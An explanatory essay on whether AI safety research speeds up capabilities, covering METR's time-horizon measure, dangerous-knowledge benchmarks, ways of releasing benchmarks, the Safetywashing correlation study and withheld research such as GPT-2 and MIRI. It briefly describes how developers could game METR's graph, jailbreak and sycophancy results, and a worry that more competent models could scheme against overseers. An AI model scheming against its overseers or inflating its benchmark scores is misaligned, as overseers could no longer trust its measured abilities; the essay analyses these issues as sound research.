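METR began as ARC Evals, a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and studies whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. Its best-known measure expresses a model's ability as a length of time. METR pays professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

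P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function used earlier for RLHF. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete about 82 per cent of one-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

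*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A year later, on a larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

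METR publishes its analysis code and results but keeps most of the tasks private. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts 34 of 228 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, each with a request not to train on it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* states that about 34 per cent of HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the tasks, had public solutions, but that figure covers the full collection, and METR used only part of it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that METR labels every task by how much of it is public, so METR can test whether the public ones distort its results.

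When METR removed the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Training on the tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a real improvement at optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 also handled well elsewhere. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in its own simple checks.

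Developers could train models to do better on METR's time-horizon measure without access to any leaked tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which frontier models improved during 2025, and that METR had published a description of each HCAST task. A company could commission similar exercises from a data vendor, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen its model's measured horizon. The post does not claim that any company has done this. Most of the tasks involve cybersecurity and machine learning, which OpenAI has openly tried to improve for its coding products, so it would be training on similar work even if METR did not exist.

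### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

Christiano defended this kind of publication in 2023. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, results and observations about where models fail, and also small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. He argued that developers who underestimate their models will invest too little in security and other precautions, and that governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk by tens of per cent, and that the benefit of sharing was 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress.

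He called the second figure a wild guess, but gave reasons to expect the harm to be small. The people pushing hardest for more capable AI work with the models every day, so they learn less from a published evaluation than anyone else does. They were also already short of chips and trained staff, and more enthusiasm would not provide either. He repeated the argument he had made about RLHF, that progress made early leaves less to discover later. For agents built from language models, he guessed that bringing progress forward by one day would slow it by half a day later. He also thought a day near the arrival of dangerous systems was worth about two days in 2023. On those figures, the half day gained later is worth one day in 2023, which exactly offsets the day lost.

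Christiano also thought better agents might be good for safety in themselves, because they break their work into steps that people can read. Oliver Habryka disagreed. He expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make the agents' reasoning harder to follow. Developers have since done much more end-to-end training, though agents still write out intermediate steps and use tools made for people. Habryka nevertheless thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

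Most senior people in the field seem to have thought that funding capability measurements would do more good than harm. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the Open Philanthropy grants for this work, put the question to 47 people with years of full-time work on AI risk and reported the answers in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*. She told them that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. But 11 said their first instinct was to feel torn, so the agreement was less solid than it appears. Nate Soares, one of the four who answered that they had no idea, feared that evaluations would give false reassurance and thought nobody had a workable plan for responding to a bad result. Habryka's support depended on what the money paid for. He was comfortable with small fine-tuning runs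 but thought a $5 million run to train agents in game environments would be bad.

The survey records what informed people believed before the time-horizon graph existed. The graph is a better test of Christiano's argument because it became famous outside the field. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's trend in its *2026* essay and called the performance of long-horizon agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". Investors are outsiders who learn from published evaluations, as Christiano predicted, but they respond by investing.

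*Measuring is not enough anymore*, by someone who had written a task for METR, makes this objection in full. It argues that the graph is more useful to companies and investors than to the public, and compares it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies came to treat that rate as a pace they had to match, which helped make the forecast come true. The essay also says that companies deliberately aim for higher scores on METR's graph, but offers no evidence.

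In the 2024 debate about capabilities benchmarks, one participant had already noted that a benchmark designed to convince skeptics that AI is powerful will also convince skeptical investors. A METR researcher answered this worry by saying that if METR's time-horizon graph mainly drove investment, companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, customers would choose products by time horizon, and leaked plans would name a 16-hour horizon as the next quarter's goal. He had seen none of these. A participant who appeared to work at a frontier developer added that the company's interest in long tasks had nothing to do with METR's benchmark.

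Neither reply rules out an effect on investors, who can be influenced by METR without consulting it. But an essay that cites a graph is weak evidence that the graph changed anyone's investments. Sequoia was already a major investor in AI, and in early 2026 it could have cited revenue or the coding agents its own staff used. The graph probably had more effect on people who had no other way to judge the trend, including sceptical investors but also journalists and officials, on whom the benefit of publication depends.

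### Tests of biology and hacking

The main worry with tests of dangerous knowledge is misuse by a reader or a user. A set of virology questions would do little to improve a model at most tasks, but it could help someone who wants to cause an outbreak, or help a developer build a model that would assist that person.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind. Its public set contains more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on the background and neighbouring topics of hazardous work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialists reviewed the questions, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. The method depends on the assumption that a model which knows the neighbouring material probably knows some of the dangerous material too. Li and colleagues also used the questions to test unlearning,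 which removes knowledge from a trained model. Developers who use WMDP are therefore meant to lower their models' scores, though one contributor worried that somebody would try to raise them.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical work, including how to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, explains that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. Experts scored only 21.1 per cent on the part without images. The test's makers still restrict access to it. Advice on solving laboratory problems is hard to find in writing, so a public file of expert answers could help people who lack experience, even if no single question is dangerous. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* also warns that published solutions to any such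 test can end up in the training data of later models. A high score could then reflect memorised answers, or a dangerous capability that the test had helped to create.

In 2025 and 2026, evaluators have mostly published scores without the questions behind them. The Beam report gives the subject of each biology test, the number of questions in the virology test and the experts' score on it, so readers can interpret the result without learning any virology. METR has become more open about its methods but still protects its tasks. In 2023 it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or details of the agents. It now publishes its data and names its scaffolds, but it runs private tasks on open models only through hosting companies that agree not to keep anything.

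Hacking tests are harder to handle because they combine both kinds of risk. A typical task gives the model a simulated computer system and a hidden piece of text to find, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Developers can train on these tasks directly, and the skill has commercial value for defending networks as well as attacking them. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six of METR's tasks in the two-to-four-hour range because most were hacking exercises and Anthropic was wary of training on those. If this guess is right, Anthropic passed up an easy gain on a famous benchmark because it considered the skill dangerous.

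### Ways to release a benchmark

Evaluators can keep some of a benchmark's tasks private so that publishing it doesn't hand developers a full training set. They publish the other tasks to show researchers what the test is like, and score models on the private ones. Comparing results on the two sets is also useful, because a model that does much better on the public tasks may have trained on them, as METR's check of Opus 4.6 illustrates. Evaluators still have to send the private tasks to the company that runs the model, so this method depends on the company not keeping them.

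Evaluators can add a canary string, a long random code found nowhere else, to the part they publish. Developers then remove every document containing the code from their training data. If a model can recite the code, its developer didn't remove them all. The method takes almost no effort, but it relies on developers' cooperation and fails when somebody copies the questions without the code or discusses the answers on a forum. It would not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because the solutions were in public repositories long before the benchmark existed. OpenAI recommends combining canary strings with password protection, which at least keeps out automatic web crawlers.

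Evaluators could also delay releasing tasks until models have mastered them, as someone who contributed a task to METR has suggested they routinely do. Outsiders could then use the tasks to check the published results, and developers would gain little from them. But outsiders could not find faults in the tasks while the scores still mattered. Three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet many faults remained until OpenAI's audit 18 months later.

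Requiring people to apply for access to a test works better for preventing misuse than for preventing faster progress. The keepers of a virology test can give it to AI companies and refuse strangers, and the companies have a commercial interest in products that don't help anyone make a weapon. With a test of coding or research ability, the companies that would apply could also use it to speed up their own work. An evaluator can keep the test and run it for them, but they can still learn from the scores which of two models is better.

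None of these measures would have stopped Sequoia from using METR's graph, since about 85 per cent of the tasks were private and the investors needed only the trend. Evaluators can limit competition over scores by changing how they report results. When Christiano made his case in 2023, one commenter feared that companies would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task across all models. ARC Evals had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. METR now names the models, though it has avoided a ranked leaderboard and does not colour the graph by company. The METR researcher who defended the graph also considered releasing results less often or with less publicity, but found neither appealing because officials and the public would also learn about new capabilities later.

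## A test of whether safety benchmarks measure capabilities

Some benchmarks measure safety, for example how often a model repeats a falsehood or helps with a crime. A larger model may do better on these tests too, which lets its developer present ordinary capabilities work as safety progress. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and eleven co-authors, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, is named after this practice and tests which safety benchmarks make it possible.

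### From a table of scores to one correlation

The researchers begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. They standardise every column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others.

They then use principal component analysis to turn each row into a single number. For a model with standardised scores z₁, z₂ and so on, this number is:

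capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

The weights w are the same for every model, and their squares add up to one. The analysis uses the weights meeting these conditions that spread out the models' combined scores the most, and the resulting combination is the first principal component. This component works as a measure of general capability if models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at the rest.

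Finally, the researchers rank the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The researchers call the result the capabilities correlation and give it as a percentage, which is 100 per cent if the two orders are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. They flip safety scores where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model.

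Here is an invented example with five models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model break its rules.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −2.1 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 70 | −0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 45 | 60 | −0.2 | 38 | 80 |
| D | 50 | 80 | 1.0 | 55 | 40 |
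| E | 55 | 90 | 1.8 | 60 | 60 |

Because there are only two capabilities benchmarks and their scores rise together, both weights are about 0.71. Model C is 0.38 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics and 0.71 below it in reading, so its capabilities score is 0.71 × (0.38 − 0.71), or about −0.2. The truthfulness ranking matches the capabilities ranking except that B and C change places, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 90 per cent. For jailbreaks the sum is 26 and the correlation is −30 per cent. In this example, a developer could raise the truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but that would not help against jailbreaks.

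### The results for models from 2023 and 2024

The study used 12 capability benchmarks and openly available models: 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have been through pretraining only. The first principal component explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78 per cent in the base models'.

For comparison, the researchers note that the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5 per cent. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. The researchers count any correlation below 40 per cent as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

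| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a model judge rates highly | 78.7 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1 |
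| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like a model's answers, or how much a model judge predicts they will, and people prefer answers from more capable models. ETHICS tests whether a model knows moral norms, which partly depends on general knowledge. More capable models did somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests how a model behaves.

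The negative results identify problems that may get worse as models become more capable. The WMDP figure follows almost automatically from the test's design, since WMDP is a knowledge test with the score inverted. The sycophancy figure is more informative, because the test doesn't require a knowledgeable model to flatter.

Calibration is an example of how much the choice of metric matters. One common metric is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model always states confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time, its error in the simplest version is:

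(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures calibration, and the second shrinks as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time has an error of 0.24, while one that is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time has an error of 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a metric that uses only the calibration term. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the calibration-only metric had a correlation of 47.9 per cent, which is above the 40 per cent threshold.

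### Studies with other models

These correlations depend on how developers trained the models in the sample. The correlation for human-written jailbreaks was −79.2 per cent among base models, which have no refusal training, and −31.4 per cent among chat models. Post-training methods have changed a great deal since 2024, so the figures may not apply to current models.

The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. The correlation between capability and safety from misaligned behaviour was −0.45 in the original 21 models, +0.07 in 19 models added later, and −0.16 in all 40. Before adding the last 13 models, the researchers predicted that the pooled correlation would be between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its uncertainty interval would exclude the earlier value. The correlation fell in that range, but the interval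 still included −0.44. The relationship may have disappeared, or the two groups of models may differ by chance.

For jailbreaks, the audit found a positive correlation of 0.34, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. *Safetywashing* had found negative correlations, between −0.28 and −0.43, on its three jailbreak tests. The results may differ because companies now train their most capable models hardest to refuse, but the two studies used different tests as well as different models. On one of the audit's jailbreak tests, half of the 22 models refused every request, which leaves little variation in scores to correlate with capabilities.

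*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards unsafe actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena. Its researchers concluded that making models more capable does not in itself make them safer. LMArena was previously called Chatbot Arena, which the 2024 study treated as an alignment benchmark. The two studies used the same user votes to measure different things, alignment in the 2024 study and general capability in *PropensityBench*, which supports the 2024 study's argument that the two are hard to tell apart.

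Truthfulness does not always rise with capability either. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, give the example of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that made up facts more often than the company's GPT-4.5. Training mainly on mathematics can improve a model's reasoning without improving its recall of facts or making it more likely to answer "I don't know". A high correlation between truthfulness and capability in one generation of models is therefore weak evidence that greater capability alone will make the next generation truthful.

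### Why a correlation across models says little about a method

The capabilities correlation compares different models, but the externalities of a safety method depend on what happens when somebody applies it to one model. Raters generally prefer more capable models, yet in InstructGPT, RLHF led raters to prefer a small model to the much larger GPT-3 without giving the small model GPT-3's general abilities. A high correlation means that a developer can raise the safety score by improving capabilities, but there may be other ways to raise it.

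A low or negative correlation does not guarantee that a method is harmless either. Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks by training it on inputs altered to cause mistakes. Among image classifiers trained this way, resistance to such attacks had a −41.8 per cent correlation with ordinary accuracy. But Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that other research on adversarial training had improved the overall performance of language models.

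The sample of 26 chat models is also small, and the models aren't independent, because eight are Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes. Even if they were independent, a measured correlation of 40 per cent would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70 per cent. The correlations near 80 per cent are strong enough to identify benchmarks that mostly follow capability in this sample, but the 40 per cent threshold cannot sort the others reliably.

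The test also does not measure how publishing a benchmark affects its readers. GPQA's correlation of 77.7 per cent would be the same if its creators had never released it.

### Comparing a model with and without the method

A more direct test, based on the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, is to measure a model's safety and general capabilities before and after applying a safety method. Any gain in general capabilities is the method's direct externality.

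Researchers already make similar comparisons to check that safety methods do not make models less useful. *SEDATE* (2026), for example, describes a method that makes language models safer by intervening on a core set of neurons. It compares seven models with and without the intervention on five tests unrelated to safety, including school mathematics and summarisation. The same comparison would also reveal an unexpected gain, provided the tests are hard enough. If a model already answers nearly every school mathematics question correctly, the test can show a loss after an intervention but hardly any gain.

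This test gives mixed results on the earlier cases. It would detect the externality of process supervision, which improved mathematics scores. For InstructGPT, it would have shown losses on several standard tests and missed the commercial value. The induction-head paper proposed no change to any model, so there would have been nothing to compare.

*Safetywashing* doubts that a norm of holding the model constant will last. Once a safety benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise the score by any means, including using a larger model. For example, early research on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures proposed metrics that controlled for ordinary accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. The paper therefore calls for benchmarks designed to remove the influence of capability, and it asks anyone who creates a safety benchmark to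 report its capabilities correlation.

They also use the correlation to choose what to study. They argue that if a safety property improves as developers spend more on training, safety researchers should leave it to the developers and work on problems that persist or grow. This is sensible if the property improves early enough. It is less convincing for a problem that larger models will eventually not have but that could cause a disaster first.

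### The safety-capabilities ratio and x-risk sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and that more cautious researchers avoid general capabilities externalities altogether. They reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future problems. They say that many neglected problems can be studied without stronger models, and that researchers who need such models can wait for the rest of the field to build them.

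The ratio is difficult to calculate because safety has no common unit. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data and code from the 2024 study to compare nine safety benchmarks whose scores correlate weakly or negatively with capabilities. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of these benchmarks had very low correlations with one another. Safety therefore isn't a single quantity even after the influence of capability is removed, and a method could have an excellent ratio on jailbreaks but a poor one on sycophancy.

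People also disagree about which changes count as safety gains. Jha and colleagues point out that a model that makes up fewer facts spreads less misinformation. Researchers who fear an AI takeover may dislike the same change, because it makes the model more competent and could help it scheme against its overseers. Jha and colleagues leave the question of how often work on hallucinations has this effect to future experiments.

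For effects that are hard to measure, Hendrycks and Mazeika offer the x-risk sheet, a 15-item questionnaire about a paper's effect on existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Some items cover how the work makes advanced AI safer. Others cover whether it helps with general goals, such as reasoning, efficiency or following clear instructions, and whether people's skill at the task correlates with their general cognitive ability. In one item, researchers argue against their own work by naming a way it could speed up general capabilities.

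Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, some of which they helped write. One paper introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged on the sheet that this contributed to capabilities research, but they left the box for general goals unticked because other tools already gave similar speedups.

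The sheet was useful in that example because testing the finished agents would not have revealed the faster software. But the people who judged the effect too small to count had an interest in the answer, and the sheet doesn't require an estimate that an outsider could check.

### Should safety researchers avoid every externality?

Paul Christiano objected to the cautious version of this advice in an online discussion soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought avoiding all safety work that also improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in AI adoption. His examples were RLHF and robustness, the ability of a system to keep working under unusual or hostile conditions.

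An advocate of the cautious rule replied that safety researchers would still have plenty to do. The advocate thought most research on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, honesty, transparency and trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model) had no side effect on general capabilities. Christiano disagreed about several of these areas because of their commercial value, which the advocate did not count as a general capability.

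They also disagreed about the ratio itself. Christiano compared a project that yields one unit of safety and no capabilities with one that yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities, for similar labour. The ratio favours the first, but he preferred the second. He suggested judging a project by:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

X is the harm done by one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety. The first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X, so the second is better if X is less than 9. The formula makes the disagreement clearer, but neither side offered a way to measure X.

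The advocate's main reply was that even if the right goal is a better balance, researchers who weigh each case will often get it wrong, because the effects are uncertain and they have commercial and competitive reasons to find their own work harmless. A simple rule against externalities would protect them from that bias. The advocate thought alignment teams had already made this mistake with InstructGPT, because it led to ChatGPT and the investment that followed.

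Christiano blamed the publicity around ChatGPT's release instead. He said Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research without generating any excitement. He also expected that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities entirely, they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. He guessed that even adding another tenth to the capabilities workforce would speed it up by only about 3 per cent, because researchers get in one another's way and progress depends heavily on computing power.

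Another participant answered that safety researchers produce unusually valuable ideas, citing Christiano's own work on human feedback. The participant expected interpretability to be the next example and linked to the H3 paper. Christiano thought such ideas mattered much less than spending money on larger models. He thought any speedup from people concerned about safety had come almost entirely from such spending, above all on training GPT-3. They had done this deliberately, so it was not a side effect of safety research.

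He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule, that researchers should not build more capable models to study safety problems sooner. Much of that work can wait until such models exist, when it will be just as easy. By contrast, a permanent ban on research with externalities would prevent the useful work in those areas from ever getting done.

The narrower rule is easier to defend because researchers know when they are scaling up a model. The broader rule requires them to foresee side effects, which is harder. The advocate's own list of safe topics included transparency, which had just helped to inspire H3. *Safetywashing* later found that intuitive arguments are a poor guide even to which benchmarks correlate with capabilities. Measurement does not fully solve the problem either. RLHF lowered several standard test scores, so a rule based on those scores would have allowed InstructGPT, the work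 that the advocate blamed most. The x-risk sheet would have flagged it, since its list of general goals includes helpfulness and following clear instructions.

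## What happened when research was withheld

Researchers who expect a result to speed up capabilities can withhold it by keeping it private, delaying its publication or sharing it only with chosen readers. Outsiders can rarely tell how much time this gains, because they don't know what the researchers found. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is an exception. OpenAI held back the full model for nine months, during which other people rebuilt it and described how. GPT-2 wasn't safety research, and OpenAI worried more about misuse than about faster progress, but the time others took to rebuild the model can be measured.

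### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the text of 8 million web pages. The model could continue a news story for several paragraphs, although getting a good sample usually took a few attempts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions' weights (the parameter values after training).

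OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It also acknowledged that the techniques were part of fundamental AI research, so nobody could control work on them without slowing AI as a whole.

OpenAI then released larger versions in steps, a procedure known as staged release. A version with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company gave four research organisations early access to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

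Other groups caught up quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet released a full-size replica to the public.

Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 later that month. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the published code of Grover, a model built to study machine-written fake news, and collected their own training text from web pages linked on Reddit. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most datasets, the replica predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

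The staged release therefore delayed public access to a model like GPT-2 by about six months. Continuing for the rest of the nine-month schedule had little further benefit, but OpenAI did so to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

Those six months measure the effect of withholding a trained model after publishing a paper about it. The students already knew that a larger network trained on more text would work, and roughly how to build one. If OpenAI had kept the paper secret too, the students would probably have needed longer, but the case doesn't show how much. The lag was shorter for organisations with their own computing power. Nvidia had already trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2, so withholding the weights can hardly have slowed the most capable developers.

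The lag also depended on restraint. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish a replica and changed his mind after discussing it with other researchers. The company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover also held back their larger models for a time. But a single group can end a delay that all the others respect. If six groups have replicated a model and each independently has a one in four chance of publishing it, the probability that at least one does so is:

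1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.82

A delay that depends on the cost of training also ends as computing becomes cheaper. Willison (2026), a blogger on software and AI, quotes a developer's estimate that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2. By January 2026, the developer needed about three hours and $73 to train a model with a higher average score than GPT-2 on 22 tests.

### What OpenAI learned from the delay

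OpenAI used the time to look for misuse on websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues report that some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but showed little technical understanding and no sign of having the resources to do it. The discussion followed media coverage of GPT-2 and had declined by mid-May. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* describes an overblown press reaction to OpenAI's caution, so withholding the model probably caused some of the interest in misusing it. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's power for publicity.

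In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, that the delay had worked, or that skilled groups had misused it without being detected. The Brown replica makes it less convincing that the delay worked, because a comparable model had been public for more than two months by November and OpenAI still hadn't seen discussion of misuse turn into actual misuse. The delay probably prevented little harm by unskilled users.

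OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 produced some useful measurements. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The company also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, far below the 99.9 per cent or more that OpenAI thought a deployed system would probably need.

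Withholding the larger versions had modest drawbacks. OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each partner, and researchers without an agreement could study only the smaller versions until August. The Brown group asked the GPT-2 researchers several times for details of their evaluation and got no useful answer, while OpenAI mostly failed to find out how far other replication projects had got. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered the withholding pointless once others had replicated the model, though some people praised OpenAI for starting a discussion.

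### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Many of the arguments in the dispute over GPT-2 came from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after warning the manufacturer. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether those arguments also hold for AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They compared how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who want to prevent misuse.

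They consider two main factors for attackers. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. The second is whether attackers can understand the publication and apply it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

Different parts of a publication help different people. An original idea is most useful to skilled researchers who hadn't thought of it, code helps less skilled users, and weights help people who can't afford the training. OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights therefore made sense as protection against spammers, who could do little with the paper alone. But slowing down AI would have required withholding the idea, which the paper made available on the first day to everyone who could build on it.

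For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same two factors and add others. Publication helps defenders more if it leads people to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if the people who need it can adopt it easily. Software flaws tend to meet these conditions, because a manufacturer can often repair one within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet. Many uses of AI exploit social habits that are harder to change. For example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update will stop people from recognising colleagues by their voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

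Their framework covers deliberate misuse, but they suggest it can also cover people who apply research carelessly. It fits capabilities externalities if the "attackers" are developers who use a safety paper to build stronger models faster, and the "defenders" are people working to make those models safe. A leading developer may be above the Goldilocks zone for a given training method, and most hobbyists may be below it. In that case, the companies most likely to benefit are those with enough engineers and computing power to copy the method but no comparable research of their own. Safety researchers outside the companies also gain a great deal, because they have fewer chances to discover the result themselves.

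Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence of publishing that another group will soon release the same work. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose two groups have the same result, and each publishes because it expects the other to. Each may be right that its own paper changes little, yet together they release something both would have preferred to keep private. This is a good reason to ignore the other group when setting a rule for the field, but an estimate of what one paper adds still has to account for that group.

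### MIRI's secret research programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, withheld ideas as well as finished products. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

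MIRI was trying to make vague concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, clear enough for engineers to use. It could not predict whether this would help capabilities, and it illustrated the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. Users can then see how large an error can be, but the calculation is no faster. Ideas of this kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't classify a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI thought that years might pass before anyone knew which of the two examples a new insight resembled, so it was prepared for very long delays before publishing.

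MIRI withheld research partly out of caution about capabilities and partly because it expected to work faster without having to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought when they worried about where these might lead. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew that nothing would be shared outside. Secrecy may therefore have helped MIRI develop ideas as well as keep them from spreading, but the evidence consists of the researchers' own reports.

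Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted its director, Nate Soares, as saying that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had looked for a foundation for alignable AI that did not depend on the usual machine learning methods. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others looked for ways to rescue the work. Soares later urged interpretability researchers to prepare for secrecy.

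MIRI's policy of withholding research probably delayed capabilities very little. MIRI had argued in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to general AI, its own ideas would have little time to influence capabilities research. The most capable systems since then have come from deep learning, which MIRI's project was trying to do without. The withheld research may still contain an idea that would make AI more powerful, even though it failed to make AI safe, but only people who have seen the results can judge that.

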